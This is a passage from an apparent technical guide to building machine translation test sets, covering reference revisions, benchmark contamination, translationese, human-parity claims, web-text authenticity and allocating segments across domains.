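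Correcting the reference translations can raise or lower scores. Dale and colleagues describe a revision of the Norwegian Bokmål translations that changed two thirds of the sentences and removed anglicisms and word-for-word renderings. The new references were harder for systems to match. Literal references probably favour systems that translate literally. In Standard Moroccan Tamazight, two linguists corrected spelling mistakes, mistranslations and other errors in 36% of the sentences, and scores went up. Misspelt references lower the scores of systems that spell correctly.

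FLORES+ is still growing. Maillard, Burchell and colleagues (2024) report in *Findings of the WMT 2024 Shared Task* that ten submissions, covering 16 languages, extended or improved FLORES+ and a related set of training data. The 2025 additions included Southern Uzbek and two varieties of Ladin, a language of northern Italy. The organisers forbid contributors even to consult machine translations, and encourage them to have a second native speaker verify the work. WMT invited further contributions in 2026.

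Some translations of FLORES+ sentences come from outside this process. For *Crowdsourcing Piedmontese to Test LLMs on Non-Standard Orthography* (2026), volunteers translated randomly chosen sentences into Piedmontese, a language of north-western Italy. Some volunteers summarised lists or left out details. These translations may suit research on informal spelling, but using them as references would lower the score of a system that translated every detail.

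### Test sentences in the training data

A test set is contaminated for a system trained on its sentences. To limit contamination, Goyal and colleagues kept 992 of the 3,001 sentences behind an evaluation server and made the other 2,009 public.

In *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation*, Kocyigit, Briakou and colleagues (2025) measured the effect by adding WMT's 2023 test set to the training data of models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. When the data contained each source text together with its translation, BLEU rose by up to 9 points for the smaller model and up to 30 for the larger one. The larger model's English–German score rose from 31.0 to 34.3 after one copy late in training, and to 47.6 after 100 copies. Adding only the source texts or only the translations had no consistent effect. For three languages that the models had otherwise never seen, even 100 copies of the pairs made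 no measurable difference by the end of training.

Before the experiment, Kocyigit and colleagues searched their training data, which came from public collections, for the test sentences. They removed 900 of 3,036 FLORES examples (about 30%) because of overlaps, compared with 7% of the WMT set. Most of the overlaps involved only the source or only the translation, which does little harm according to their own results.

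Some models, however, have trained on complete pairs. In *When Flores Bloomz Wrong*, Tan, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined Bloomz, whose documented training data include FLORES. On FLORES, Bloomz scored between 40 and 90 BLEU when translating into several languages, but on other test sets its scores from English into Malayalam, Odia and Tamil were close to zero. It even scored above 10 on FLORES when translating into a few languages from Ewe and Māori, on which it had never trained. Bloomz had memorised the translations and could recall them from clues in the source, so scores can be inflated even when the language pair tested is unusual.

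Tan and colleagues suggest replacing the names in the source sentences to detect memorisation. When they replaced every name, Bloomz lost 10 to 20 BLEU. But they scored the output against the original references, which still contained the old names, so correct translations lost points too. Llama 3.1, which they used as an uncontaminated comparison, lost about 10 BLEU.

Fresh texts avoid this problem. In *From LLM to NMT*, Enis and Hopkins (2024) compared Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus with Google Translate and NLLB in 36 languages. For each language, they used 100 FLORES sentences and 100 from BBC articles published after Claude's training data ended. Claude beat both competitors for 58% of the languages when translating FLORES into English, but for only 25% when translating the BBC texts. Enis and Hopkins estimated that FLORES overstated Claude's relative performance by 1 to 2 percentage points.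 The BBC data also had weaknesses. A program paired the articles with their translations, partly by matching pictures, and the BBC's journalists may have used Google Translate for drafts, which would distort the results for translation out of English. Claude 3 Opus is also several generations old, so the figures are weak evidence about current models.

Chen and colleagues ran a more controlled test in 2026. They had GPT-5.5 rewrite 200 FLORES sentences for 27 combinations of language and place, replacing people, places and events but keeping the sentence structure. One annotator who had lived in the place corrected each version. The new sentences had new English references, so correct translations did not lose points for using the new names.

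The rankings of 32 models with downloadable weights hardly changed, with rank correlations of at least 0.93 in every version. Most models' average scores moved by no more than about 2 BLEU, but Aya Expanse 8B lost 8.9 and Seed-X-PPO-7B lost 9.7. Seed-X was 5.7 points ahead of Hy-MT2-30B, another translation model, on the original sentences but level with it on the rewritten ones. Such a change barely affects a rank correlation. Chen and colleagues suspect that Aya and Seed-X had adapted too closely to FLORES, but they found no direct evidence of memorised text, since neither model used words from the old references much more often than other models did.

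### Too easy for some languages, too specialised for others

Goyal and colleagues reasonably chose English Wikimedia articles because they were looking for topics of general interest and many smaller Wikipedias had few articles with well-formed sentences. But a convenience sample from English websites is not equally difficult for everyone.

The rewritten sentences show how much content matters when the language stays the same. Compared with the FLORES originals, the 32 models averaged 0.9 BLEU more on Chinese sentences about the United States and 4.3 less on those about Singapore. In the hand check, the ten models made 199 errors in the sentences about the United States and 277 in those about China. Of those 277 errors, 54 were mistakes in writing Chinese names in the Latin alphabet, which did not occur in the American version. A test set of translated English articles will contain fewer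 such names than texts from China do, so it may be too easy. The same articles also include sports and seasons that Jinghpaw speakers rarely write about.

Taguchi and colleagues recommend less technical and more culturally neutral sentences with fewer names. Such sentences would suit a test of basic grammar and vocabulary but would make the set less representative for a news service, whose texts are full of names. Removing everything that is hard to translate into some language could also make the set even easier for the languages that systems already handle well.

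### Checks before relying on a benchmark

The easiest check is to read some of the source sentences alongside texts from the target population. A hospital that did this would soon notice that FLORES has 67 sentences on health and more than 1,500 on travel. It should also check the original language of the texts, because those in FLORES were all first written in English.

Next, a native speaker should review translations from the part of the benchmark that will provide the scores. Fifty sentences are enough to find serious problems if each comes from a different, randomly chosen article. If 10 of the 50 are badly wrong, the true share of bad translations is probably between about 10% and 30%. The developer should then look for a corrected version. Either way, the developer should report the version number, since revisions to the references change the scores.

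To check for contamination, the developer can translate a hundred or so texts published after the systems' training data ended. All systems may score lower on these because the texts are harder. If one system's score falls much more than its competitors' scores, that is a reason to distrust its benchmark score, although the system may just be weaker on the new kind of text.

The most useful comparison is between scores on the benchmark and scores on a small random sample of the developer's own texts. If the same system scores higher on both, the developer can use the benchmark for routine comparisons between versions of a system. If the order reverses by more than chance would explain, as it did with the Jinghpaw narratives, the developer should rely on the sample.

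## Collecting authentic source texts

A developer who cannot rely on a ready-made benchmark has to collect source texts, preferably authentic ones. The word "authentic" covers three properties, and a text can have one without the others:

- Someone first wrote or said the text in the source language. The Jinghpaw sentences in FLORES+ lack this property because they are translations from English.
- Someone produced the text for a purpose of their own. A sentence that a linguist invents to test pronouns lacks this property.
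- The text still has its natural form and context. A social media post loses these if a collector corrects its spelling or cuts it out of its thread.

Each of these properties makes a test set harder to build. Texts originally written in the source language must be collected separately for each language. Texts written for a real purpose may be under copyright, and whole documents take annotators longer to read than single sentences. A developer can reasonably give up a property that doesn't matter for the score being measured. For example, invented sentences are fine for checking pronouns, and a service that translates product labels has little use for long documents. Using translated source texts is harder to justify, because they can raise every system's score without anyone noticing.

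### Why translated texts are easier to translate

Zhang and Toral (2019) explain in *The Effect of Translationese in Machine Translation Test Sets* that translations tend to be simpler, more standardised and more explicit than original texts, and keep some traces of the source language. For example, a British reporter might write that a minister threw an aide under the bus, and a translator might turn this into Chinese as "blamed the aide to save himself". A system that translates the Chinese back into English only has to handle a plain statement, because the translator has already interpreted the idiom. The order of the clauses may also still follow the English.

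Until 2018, about half of a typical WMT test set consisted of such text. The organisers had articles in both languages translated and used the same sentence pairs for both directions, which halved the cost. For Chinese–English in 2017, 1,000 of the 2,001 sentences came from Chinese articles and 1,001 from English ones. Zhang and Toral took the human scores for 17 translation directions from 2016 to 2018 and recalculated them separately for original and translated source texts. These are some of the results for the top-ranked systems:

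| Direction and year | Whole test set | Original source | Translated source |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–Turkish, 2017 | 53.4 | 40.0 | 65.2 |
| English–Czech, 2018 | 67.2 | 60.6 | 74.4 |
| German–English, 2018 | 79.9 | 76.1 | 84.2 |
| Chinese–English, 2018 | 78.8 | 77.5 | 80.8 |
| Russian–English, 2018 | 81.0 | 80.9 | 81.0 |

The top score was 0.1 to 13.4 points lower on original text than on the whole test set in all 34 cases (several directions appeared in more than one year). The median gap between translated and original text was about 8 points overall, about 11 for translation out of English and about 5 for translation into English.

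Translationese may not account for all of this, because the two parts of each test set contain different articles. In the English–Turkish set, the translated part comes from Turkish news, whose names and institutions have established Turkish forms that a system has probably seen in training. The annotators also scored each translation against a reference, which was the original article for the translated part but a human translation that could contain mistakes for the other part. Whatever the cause, the score on original text is the one for developers to use, because users seldom translate text that has already been translated from the target language.

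Zhang and Toral also found that whole-set scores were less inflated where systems were better, with a correlation stronger than 0.75. Part of that correlation is built into the calculation. They measured inflation by subtracting the score on original text from the overall score, then compared it with that same original-text score, so a low score automatically goes with high inflation. Still, the table makes it plausible that translated sources inflate scores most in languages that systems handle badly, where original texts are often hardest to find.

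Rankings changed less than scores. For German–English in 2017, the correlation between the ranking on all texts and the ranking on original texts was 0.345 when every swap counted, but 0.939 when swaps between statistically tied systems were ignored. The biggest move was in Russian–English in 2016, where PROMT's rule-based system rose from fifth place to a shared first. Rankings based on automatic scores are less stable. *Statistical Power and Translationese in Machine Translation Evaluation* (Graham, Haddow and Koehn, 2020) compared rankings on the original and translated parts of WMT test sets. With BLEU, the correlation fell as low as 0.106 for one test set, compared with 0.703 in a bad case for human scores.

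### The claim of human parity

A difference of a few points in average score can decide whether a system appears to match human translators. In *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (2018), a Microsoft team claimed that its system had reached parity, which it defined as no statistically significant difference between the scores of machine and human translations. A small or noisy experiment makes parity easier to reach under this definition. The team used WMT's 2017 test set, half of which came from English articles, and had bilingual crowd workers score single sentences in random order.

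Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018), in *Attaining the Unattainable?*, repeated the comparison on 49 of the articles. Two professional translators and three language technology researchers ranked the human translation, Microsoft's and Google's. They saw the sentences in their original order, each with the ones before and after it. On text originally written in Chinese, the human translation scored clearly higher than Microsoft's (1.94 against 1.20) on TrueSkill, a rating calculated from wins and losses. On text originally written in English, Microsoft's scored slightly higher than the human translation (1.06 against 0.77), but the difference was not significant. This second result is less reliable because only eight of the articles were originally English. The Chinese articles also used 13% more different words in samples of the same length.

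The choice of judges also affected the results. On the Chinese articles, the professionals saw a gap of 1.05 between the human translation and Microsoft's, while the researchers saw a gap of 0.38, which was not significant. Even the two professionals agreed with each other only modestly.

Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, used only articles first written in Chinese. Professional translators compared human and machine translations of either single sentences or whole articles, and chose the one that better conveyed the meaning of the source. For single sentences, they preferred the machine translation in 50% of cases, and there was no significant difference between the two. For whole articles, that share fell to 37%, and the human translation was significantly ahead. In one article, the human translator always gave an app's name as "WeChat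 Move the Car", while the machine translation used "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move". Someone who sees only one of these sentences cannot notice the inconsistency.

In this experiment, removing the translated source texts was not enough to reveal the human lead, since judges who saw only single sentences still found no difference between human and machine translation. The judges in Toral and colleagues' experiment did find a difference, but they also had the surrounding text. A developer who wants to detect such errors needs both original texts and enough context.

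Graham and colleagues examined the size of the samples. The Microsoft team had reported at least 1,827 judgements per system, but many were repeat judgements of the same translations. Graham and colleagues counted only 181 different sentences, of which 92 came from Chinese articles. They also split the scores by original language:

| Source text | Different sentences | Human translation | Microsoft's best system |
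|---|---|---|---|
| First written in Chinese | 92 | 67.1 | 64.3 |
| Translated from English | 89 | 70.0 | 73.8 |
| Both | 181 | 68.5 | 69.0 |

The overall tie came from averaging a human lead on one half with a machine lead on the other. Translationese, or some other difference between the halves, therefore explains much of the original result. But the human lead of 2.8 points on Chinese articles was not significant either, which could mean that the human and machine translations were equally good or that 92 sentences were too few to show a difference.

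A test's statistical power is the probability that it will detect a difference that really exists. Graham and colleagues calculate that when two translators are so close that one gets the lower score in 47% of comparisons, a test with 55 documents has an 8% chance of detecting the difference, and one with about 1,500 segments has an 81% chance. Läubli and colleagues found a difference on whole articles using only 55 documents. Graham and colleagues object to the small sample, but that objection would be strong only if the result had been a tie. A more relevant weakness is that the significance test treats the four translators' choices as independent although they judged the same articles, which makes the result less certain than it looks.

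Graham and colleagues then ran a larger evaluation using only Chinese articles. Crowd workers scored segments in order, with the rest of the document available. The human translation averaged 80.3 over 902 segments and the machine translation 76.5 over 863, a significant difference. When the workers scored whole documents instead, the human translation still averaged higher, at 78.9 to 76.0, but the difference was not significant with little more than 100 documents each. Having workers score each segment with the whole document available is therefore a good compromise, because they can notice inconsistencies and the sample stays large.

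WMT stopped using translated source texts in 2019, after an early version of this analysis appeared, and its annotators now see segments in the context of their documents. Kocmi and colleagues report that, even with these changes, the human reference was in the top group for only six of 15 language pairs in WMT's 2025 evaluation. The references came from several agencies, so some may have been poor. Still, the lead that researchers found for human translators over one system in 2018 is weak evidence of how they compare with the best systems today.

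### What to clean and what to leave

Text collected from the web often contains errors. *The Suboptimal WMT Test Sets and Its Impact on Human Parity* (2023) examined 130 English news documents from WMT's 2020 test set and found 101 faults in 42 of them. Nearly two thirds of the faults involved quotation marks, mostly missing closing ones. The others included missing spaces, missing headlines, photo captions in the middle of the text, stray dates, and typos such as "though" for "through".

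The researchers corrected the 21 worst documents, had two online systems translate the original and corrected versions into Korean, and asked 15 colleagues to rank the results against a human translation. The share of judgements in which the machine did at least as well as the human fell from 41.5% to 38.4% for one system and from 33.9% to 28.5% for the other. These figures don't fully support the researchers' conclusion that faulty source texts lead to false claims of parity, because the human translation was well ahead of both systems even before the corrections. With 874 judgements per version, chance could explain the smaller drop but is less likely to explain the larger one. The experiment covered only one language pair, and in the researchers' own example the second system's translation got worse after they added a missing quotation mark.

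Some of the faults may be normal newspaper style. English-language newspapers leave out the closing quotation mark when a quotation continues in the next paragraph, and many print László Trócsányi's name without the accents that the researchers added.

Typos and slang are part of what people want translated, so a workable rule is to keep everything that would be in the text when it reaches the translation system in normal use, and to repair only what the collection process added or lost. Developers would keep a misspelling in a Mastodon post because the writer put it there, but they would restore a missing headline or a caption that the scraper moved into the middle of an article. If a news article contains a typo, developers can check the original page. They would keep the typo if it appears there, because a reader who wants the article translated will submit the same text.

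The same rule applies to harder cases. Errors in an automatic transcript come from a program, but a service that translates videos from such transcripts will encounter them every day, so they belong in its test set, though not in that of a publisher who works from corrected transcripts. Cleaning a text can also remove the features a test is meant to measure. In its plans for 2026, WMT announced that some texts would come with a request to reproduce the writer's style, including slang such as "tbh" and drawn-out words such as "yuhuuuuuu", which cleaning would remove.

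### How WMT collected its texts in 2025

For its 2025 test set, WMT accepted only texts originally written in the source language, and kept them as whole documents or long extracts. Kocmi and colleagues describe the collection process in enough detail for others to repeat it.

In March and April 2025, a program regularly fetched random posts from the previous hour on Mastodon's original server, along with the rest of any conversation they belonged to. To filter out spam and bots, the organisers removed repeated posts, very active accounts, and accounts with words such as "bot" or "weather" in their names. They concentrated on conversations that included an image, which left 481, and chose among these for varied topics and informal language. The translation systems also received a screenshot of each conversation, because spacing, layout and pictures can convey meaning that plain text loses.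 The nine English threads in the final set are therefore natural in form and context, but they are not a typical sample of Mastodon, where many conversations have no image and no particularly colourful language.

The Charles Translator messages that replaced Mastodon posts for Czech were mostly conversations between a Czech speaker and a Ukrainian speaker. These messages are the closest in the set to a target population, since people wrote them to have them translated. The organisers kept the users' line breaks.

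For speech, the organisers ran 200 YouTube searches for videos ranging from lectures and interviews to sports and lifestyle, and collected about 2,700 videos per language. From each video they cut a random clip of 30 to 50 seconds in which people spoke at least 30% of the time. They transcribed the clips with the speech recognition program Whisper. When a transcript contained words nobody had said or lacked punctuation, they used an older version of Whisper, and for Japanese they added punctuation with another program. Competing systems received both the video and the transcript, with its errors left in.

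Before translating the Czech speech texts into German and Ukrainian, the translators watched the videos and corrected the transcripts. Their references therefore reflect what the speakers said, while a system that reads only text has to work from Whisper's uncorrected transcripts. This is fair for testing how well a system translates videos, but not for testing text translation, because the system loses points for Whisper's mistakes. For 2026, WMT planned to show annotators only the original video as the source.

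Most of the texts were recent, to limit contamination. The news articles dated from February 2025 and the English story from April. The Japanese fiction, however, consisted of two stories from 1938 and 1942 that had recently appeared in a free online archive. A recent upload offers little protection if older copies of a text are in circulation. A developer should check when a text first appeared anywhere and compare that date with each system's training cutoff.

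In the set's dialogues, a user asks an agent for something like a restaurant in Cambridge. The dialogues come with a description of what the user should achieve, so they were probably exercises rather than real requests. The Czech school material, by contrast, had a real purpose, as it came from an online portal where pupils use it.

### Web text that no person wrote

Collecting recent text from the web has become riskier because much of it may be machine-generated, a problem that began with machine translation. In *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated*, Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues (2024) matched sentences from web pages collected between 2017 and 2020 with their translations across 90 languages. Of the 6.4 billion sentences they found, 57% had versions in at least three languages. Translations from sets with eight or more languages scored about 6 points lower on an automatic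 metric than those from sets with two, so the researchers concluded that machines had produced most of the translations in the larger sets.

That conclusion is inferred from low quality, since nobody recorded how each page was produced. The 57% is a share of translated sentences, not of all sentences on the web. But the pattern was strongest in the languages where developers have the least text to choose from. In the ten languages with the fewest resources, the average sentence had versions in 8.6 languages, compared with 4.0 in the ten with the most. English sentences with versions in many languages were also shorter and easier to predict. A sample of them came mostly from low-effort advice articles, on topics such as how to be taken more seriously at work. A test set drawn from such pages would combine the simplicity of translated text with mistakes that no native writer would make.

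Language models have since added text of their own. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, ran detection programs on 5.1 million pages from 2019 to 2026 and corrected the results for the programs' known error rates. They estimate that about 24% of pages contained text written or edited by a language model in August 2026, compared with almost none before 2022. The share varied by type of page:

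| Type of page | Share with AI-written or AI-edited text, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| English only | 32.8% |
| No English | 17.0% |
| .com sites | 29.5% |
| .edu sites | 6.1% |
| .gov sites | 5.8% |
| Sites most central to the web's network of links | 11.6% |
| Least central sites | 27.5% |

These figures include pages that a person wrote and a model only polished, so they overstate how much text has no human author. They also combine old and new pages, and the share is probably higher among pages published in 2026. Anyone who follows WMT in using recent texts therefore faces a tradeoff, because such texts are less likely to be in a system's training data but more likely to be machine-generated.

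Developers can't rely on software to tell whether an individual text is original or translated. Yemanberhan, Mitra and Eiselen (2026), in *Human vs Machine Translation Detection*, asked GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4 whether a person or a machine had translated a text. On English sentences, the models identified only 14% to 30% of the machine translations. They did better on human translations, mainly because they labelled nearly everything human. On European Union legislation, Claude labelled 23% of the machine translations as machine-made, but also 26% of the human ones. The researchers also trained smaller models for the task, which did well on legal text translated by the systems in their training data. These models missed many more machine translations from other systems and domains, although they did better on passages of up to 300 tokens than on single sentences. All these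 tests compared human translations with machine ones, whereas a developer needs to distinguish original writing from both.

Native speakers may also disagree about whether a text is natural. For *HPLT 3.0* (2025), a large multilingual collection of web text, speakers of 23 languages checked random documents for unnatural text, including very obvious machine translation. One Czech annotator marked 34% of the text as unnatural and another only 1%.

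Choosing texts by where they came from is safer. Messages that users have agreed to share, recordings of unscripted conversation, and articles by named journalists at outlets that restrict the use of AI are more likely to be authentic than random pages, though none is certain to be. A developer can also search for other language versions of a page, since a short advice article that exists in a dozen languages has probably been machine-translated. Detection programs are still useful for choosing which documents to check by hand, especially for long passages.

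Some services translate a lot of machine-written text. If a company drafts product descriptions with a language model and then has them translated, a test set without such drafts would misrepresent the text it translates. The company should include them as a separate kind of text, weighted by their share of that text.

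## Spreading the test set across domains

A developer who has authentic texts from several sources must then decide how much of each to use. Human scoring is usually the largest expense and limits the size of the test set, so each extra news segment means one fewer segment from another source.

### Which domains to include

A domain is worth sampling separately if systems are likely to score differently on it, or if somebody has to decide something about that domain alone. A bank whose letters and web pages get similar scores can treat them as one domain. But if its legal department wants to know whether it can use a system for contracts, contracts need their own sample, even if they make up only 1% of what the bank translates.

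In a test set of fixed size, each additional domain leaves fewer segments for the others. If scores within a domain have a standard deviation of 20 points, 100 independent segments give a 95% confidence interval of about 4 points either side of the domain's average, and 25 segments give about 8. A test set of 300 segments can therefore give fairly precise averages for three domains or rough ones for twelve.

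WMT has no single group of users whose texts it could model its test set on. In the 2025 findings, Kocmi and colleagues say a general test could cover different subjects, styles, spelling errors, mixed languages, speech and images. They conclude that nobody can evaluate all of these, so they chose a few domains that differ in style.

### Three ways to divide the budget

The developer can give every domain the same number of segments, or copy the mix of texts that people actually translate. Another method, which statisticians call Neyman allocation, gives more segments to domains where scores vary widely, because an average of widely varying scores needs more data. If pₖ is a domain's share of use, sₖ the standard deviation of its scores and n the total number of segments, the domain gets

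nₖ = n × pₖsₖ / Σ pⱼsⱼ

Here is a hypothetical example for an app with a budget of 300 segments. The numbers in brackets are the standard errors of each domain's average.

| | News | Social media | Speech | Fiction | Standard error of weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of use | 50% | 30% | 15% | 5% | |
| Standard deviation | 10 | 15 | 30 | 20 | |
| Equal shares | 75 (1.2) | 75 (1.7) | 75 (3.5) | 75 (2.3) | 0.94 |
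| Shares by use | 150 (0.8) | 90 (1.6) | 45 (4.5) | 15 (5.2) | 0.95 |
| Neyman allocation | 100 (1.0) | 90 (1.6) | 90 (3.2) | 20 (4.5) | 0.87 |

The overall average is almost equally precise in all three cases, but the average for fiction is more than twice as precise with equal shares as with shares by use. Equal shares are therefore a good default for a developer who also wants to report each domain separately. The overall average still has to be weighted by use, and equal shares make it much less precise when one domain dominates. If news made up 97% of use and the other domains 1% each, the standard error would be 1.12 with equal shares and 0.61 with shares by use.

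To use Neyman allocation, the developer has to estimate the standard deviations first, for example by scoring 20 or 30 segments from each domain. The estimates will be rough, but small mistakes in the allocation do little harm.

The example assumes that segments are independent, so the developer should also set a minimum number of documents for each domain. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) used 23 documents from WMT's 2025 test set, and the two fiction documents accounted for 44.6% of the annotations.

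### Equal shares at WMT

In 2025, WMT aimed for about 9,000 words per domain. The English domains came close, with 8,917 to 9,921 words each, but the Czech dialogues had only 7,660. For Japanese, which is written without spaces between words, the target was about 18,000 characters.

But domains with equal numbers of words can have different numbers of segments. WMT aimed for around 100 words per segment, but the English speech clips averaged 145 and the news segments 95. Speech therefore has 62 of the 332 segments in the four main English domains, or 19% rather than an equal share of 25%, and counts for less in an average over segments.

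Kocmi and colleagues report the best human score in each domain for the 14 language pairs that annotators scored with ESA:

| Language pair | Fiction | Speech | Social media | News | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–Czech | 96.1 | 87.7 | 86.5 | 89.9 | 90.1 |
| English–Maasai | 17.5 | 8.7 | 10.9 | 8.8 | 11.5 |
| English–Ukrainian | 95.2 | 87.2 | 90.2 | 91.2 | 90.9 |
| English–Bhojpuri | 98.8 | 88.3 | 95.1 | 95.9 | 94.5 |
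| English–Japanese | 98.4 | 86.3 | 92.1 | 88.9 | 91.4 |
| English–Icelandic | 87.4 | 87.3 | 86.8 | 88.4 | 87.5 |
| English–Estonian | 96.8 | 71.0 | 88.9 | 83.0 | 84.9 |
| English–Chinese | 98.3 | 83.7 | 92.4 | 87.7 | 90.5 |
| English–Russian | 94.8 | 77.0 | 83.7 | 83.6 | 84.8 |
| English–Egyptian Arabic | 88.4 | 80.8 | 84.3 | 74.7 | 82.0 |
| English–Serbian | 98.6 | 89.5 | 96.0 | 93.5 | 94.4 |
| English–Italian | 87.0 | 71.9 | 83.4 | 86.1 | 82.1 |
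| Czech–Ukrainian | – | 89.4 | 92.9 | 94.7 | 92.3 |
| Czech–German | – | 90.4 | 95.7 | 88.8 | 91.6 |

The scores in a row can come from different systems, and some appear to belong to the human translation. The Icelandic row averages 87.5, the same as the human translation's official score. The best machine system scored 77.6. The human translation also came first overall in Estonian.

The average Estonian score depends heavily on the mix of domains. With equal shares, it is (96.8 + 71.0 + 88.9 + 83.0) / 4 = 84.9. Without speech, it rises to 89.6. If speech makes up half of the texts and the other three domains share the rest equally, it falls to 80.3. The last two averages differ by 9.3 points, more than twice the official lead of the human translation over the best machine (83.1 against 78.8). Even WMT's practice of averaging over segments raises the equal-share average by a point, to 85.9,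 because the speech clips are longer.

### Whether speech is hard and fiction easy

Speech has the lowest score in 10 of the 14 rows, and fiction has the highest in 11 of the 12 rows that include it. Kocmi and colleagues conclude that speech was the hardest domain and fiction the easiest. That is true of this test set, but there are several reasons not to extend it to speech and fiction in general.

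The English texts were the same for every target language, but fiction leads speech by 25.8 points in Estonian, 8.4 in Czech and 0.1 in Icelandic. A text's difficulty therefore depends on the target language and on who translates it, as well as on its domain.

If transcription errors explain the low speech scores, as Kocmi and colleagues suspect, a service that translates accurate transcripts should get better results. A team can test this by correcting the transcripts of a few dozen clips, translating both the original and corrected versions, and scoring all the translations against the video. If translations of the corrected transcripts score as high as news translations, the problem was mainly speech recognition.

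Speech also stood out less when two LLM judges rated WMT's human reference translations in 13 language pairs. News got the lowest score in seven of the pairs and speech in six, even though this kind of comparison can be unfair to speech. If the transcript is faulty, a translator who corrects a misheard word will seem to have mistranslated it.

The evidence that fiction is easy is even weaker, because it rests on two chapters of one story that WMT had not selected for difficulty. A year earlier, the fiction came from eight documents, and Kocmi and colleagues found it about as difficult as news and social media. The change of texts is the simpler explanation for the difference, though systems may have improved more on fiction than on other texts in the meantime.

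Error marking may also be too lenient on fiction. As Kocmi and colleagues acknowledge, a translation can contain no errors and still lose the author's voice or be less enjoyable to read. In an additional analysis for Serbian, a researcher marked errors in 40 texts, ten from each domain, along with passages that conveyed the meaning in especially natural, idiomatic language. GemTrans, a system that had ranked in the middle, had the highest share of its words in such passages, at 5.7%, compared with about 4.2% for the human translation. Claude and the online service Online-B had around 1% or less, although their official scores were about 90, compared with 81.5 for GemTrans.

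Of the 15 translations in which the researcher found no errors, 11 were of social media posts and only three were of fiction, the domain with the highest official score in Serbian. These numbers are only suggestive because they come from one annotator and 40 texts. Still, a publisher choosing a system for novels should not rely on an average of error-based scores. Asking a few readers to compare whole chapters would be more useful.

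### The domains of 2026

WMT changed both its domains and its human evaluation in 2026. For the new evaluation, which is the subject of the findings' subtitle, *Contrastive Dynamic Human Evaluation at Scale*, WMT planned to have annotators compare translations of the same text and to give weaker systems fewer and fewer judgements as the work progressed. This saves money but can leave the weaker systems with very little data in the smaller domains.

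*In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) lists six domains, none of them fiction, for 16 of the language pairs. For these pairs, it uses the best of up to 26 machine translations of each document as a substitute reference. The table shows the average MetricX score of the chosen translations. MetricX predicts errors on a scale from 0 to 25, so lower is better. Most of the documents appear once for each target language.

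| Domain | Documents | MetricX |
|---|---|---|
| Spoken | 2,090 | 1.99 |
| Software | 98 | 2.59 |
| Education | 63 | 4.35 |
| Fact-checking | 30 | 5.29 |
| Social media | 737 | 8.13 |
| News | 259 | 8.81 |

By this measure, speech is the easiest domain and news the hardest, the reverse of what the 2025 results suggest. This is probably partly because Kanojia and colleagues scored speech one utterance at a time and news by the paragraph, and a longer text has more room for errors. The metric was also given only the transcript, whereas annotators judged the translation against the video. The metric could therefore give a high score to an accurate translation of a misheard sentence. Automatic scores from different domains are comparable only if the segments have similar lengths and the metric is given the same source as the user.

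The human scores suggest that spoken texts distinguish well between systems. The translations that Kanojia and colleagues chose from a leading general-purpose model scored within two points of the strongest systems in the competition, with no clear difference on spoken documents. Those they chose from a smaller open model specialised in translation scored 14 to 17 points lower, and 24 points lower on spoken documents.

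The large number of spoken documents can also change the ranking. Spoken texts supplied 66.1% of the documents that annotators scored but only 19.8% of the segments, so counting every document equally makes this mainly a test of speech. One entry ranked 13th when its scores were averaged over segments (75.8) but 20th when they were averaged over documents (67.4).

In their report on Cohere's model, Kocmi and colleagues found software to be the easiest domain of 2026. This may hold only for systems that can follow formatting rules. *ESTS at WMT26* (2026) explains that the software texts are structured files, in which a system must translate the visible text and preserve placeholders and the labels a program uses. On Cohere's own test of structured text, Google's open model Gemma 4 31B scored 95.1 and Google Translate scored 48.8. A developer who dropped software from a test set because it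 was too easy could miss a failure that would break a customer's app.

### Variety within a domain

A test set with six domains can still lack variety if the texts within each domain are alike. Texts can differ, for example, in how far back their sentences refer. *Discourse Dependency* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) measures this distance in sentences. In its example, a story introduces John in the first sentence and a manager in the third, and the fifth sentence is "She offered him coffee." The pronoun "she" refers back two sentences and "him" refers back four, so the sentence scores 4, the larger distance. A segment gets the score of its highest-scoring sentence.

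A program finds the names and pronouns, so the developer needs no translations to calculate the score. Kim and colleagues compared the program's distances with human annotations in 80 documents and found a correlation of 0.81. Most of the program's errors made distances too short.

On WMT24++, the average distance was 52.8 sentences for fiction, 9.7 for news and 3.8 for social media. Kim and colleagues conclude that distance varies as much within domains as between them. The figures support this for fiction, where the standard deviation of 47.0 is larger than the 43.1 gap between the fiction and news averages. The case is weaker for news, where nearly all the distances are well below 50. A developer can therefore learn something about distance from domain labels, but two passages of fiction can still differ in distance as much as a typical passage of fiction and a typical news item.

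However, the measure counts back to the first mention of a name, even if the name also appears in the previous sentence. In the 2025 test set, the average distance for fiction was 222.6. The English fiction consists of 873 sentences in two chapters. If every segment mentioned a character from the opening lines, the average would be about half a chapter, or 218 sentences, so the high score may reflect little more than chapter length. Translators may need the first mention to keep a name consistent, but they rarely need to look back 200 sentences to understand who "he" refers to.

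There is some evidence that distance affects translation quality. Kim and colleagues had six language models correct English–Korean translations with different amounts of surrounding text. For segments with distances of 15 or more, human judges preferred the translations that people had corrected, while automatic metrics showed no difference. Many of these segments are probably fiction, so the judges may have been responding to style as well as distance. In WMT's 2025 results, fiction had both the longest distances and the highest scores. Either good systems handle long-distance references well, or annotators who mark errors one passage at a time overlook the failures.

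A developer can add variety without this exact measure. A news test set, for instance, could include short reports and long profiles by different journalists, with some passages taken from late in an article. Recording these features for each segment would let someone check later whether a low average comes from the whole domain or only from long texts.

### Twelve equal domains of hard text

Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *HardMTBench*, combined equal shares with a filter for difficulty. Their benchmark has 10,000 pairs of Chinese and English texts, with 833 or 834 from each of 12 domains, including finance, law, gaming and history. They started with 108,554 pairs and removed those about shopping, dining, travel and emotions. Gemini 3.1 Pro then sorted the rest into domains and rated each text from 0 to 100 for the specialist knowledge it contains (D) and for translation difficulty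 (F). It also listed the technical terms, and a formula turned their number, adjusted for the length of the text, into a third score (T). The overall hardness score is

H = 0.4D + 0.4F + 0.2T

Li and colleagues kept the texts with the highest H in each domain. The whole set averages 72.5, and no text scores below 52.

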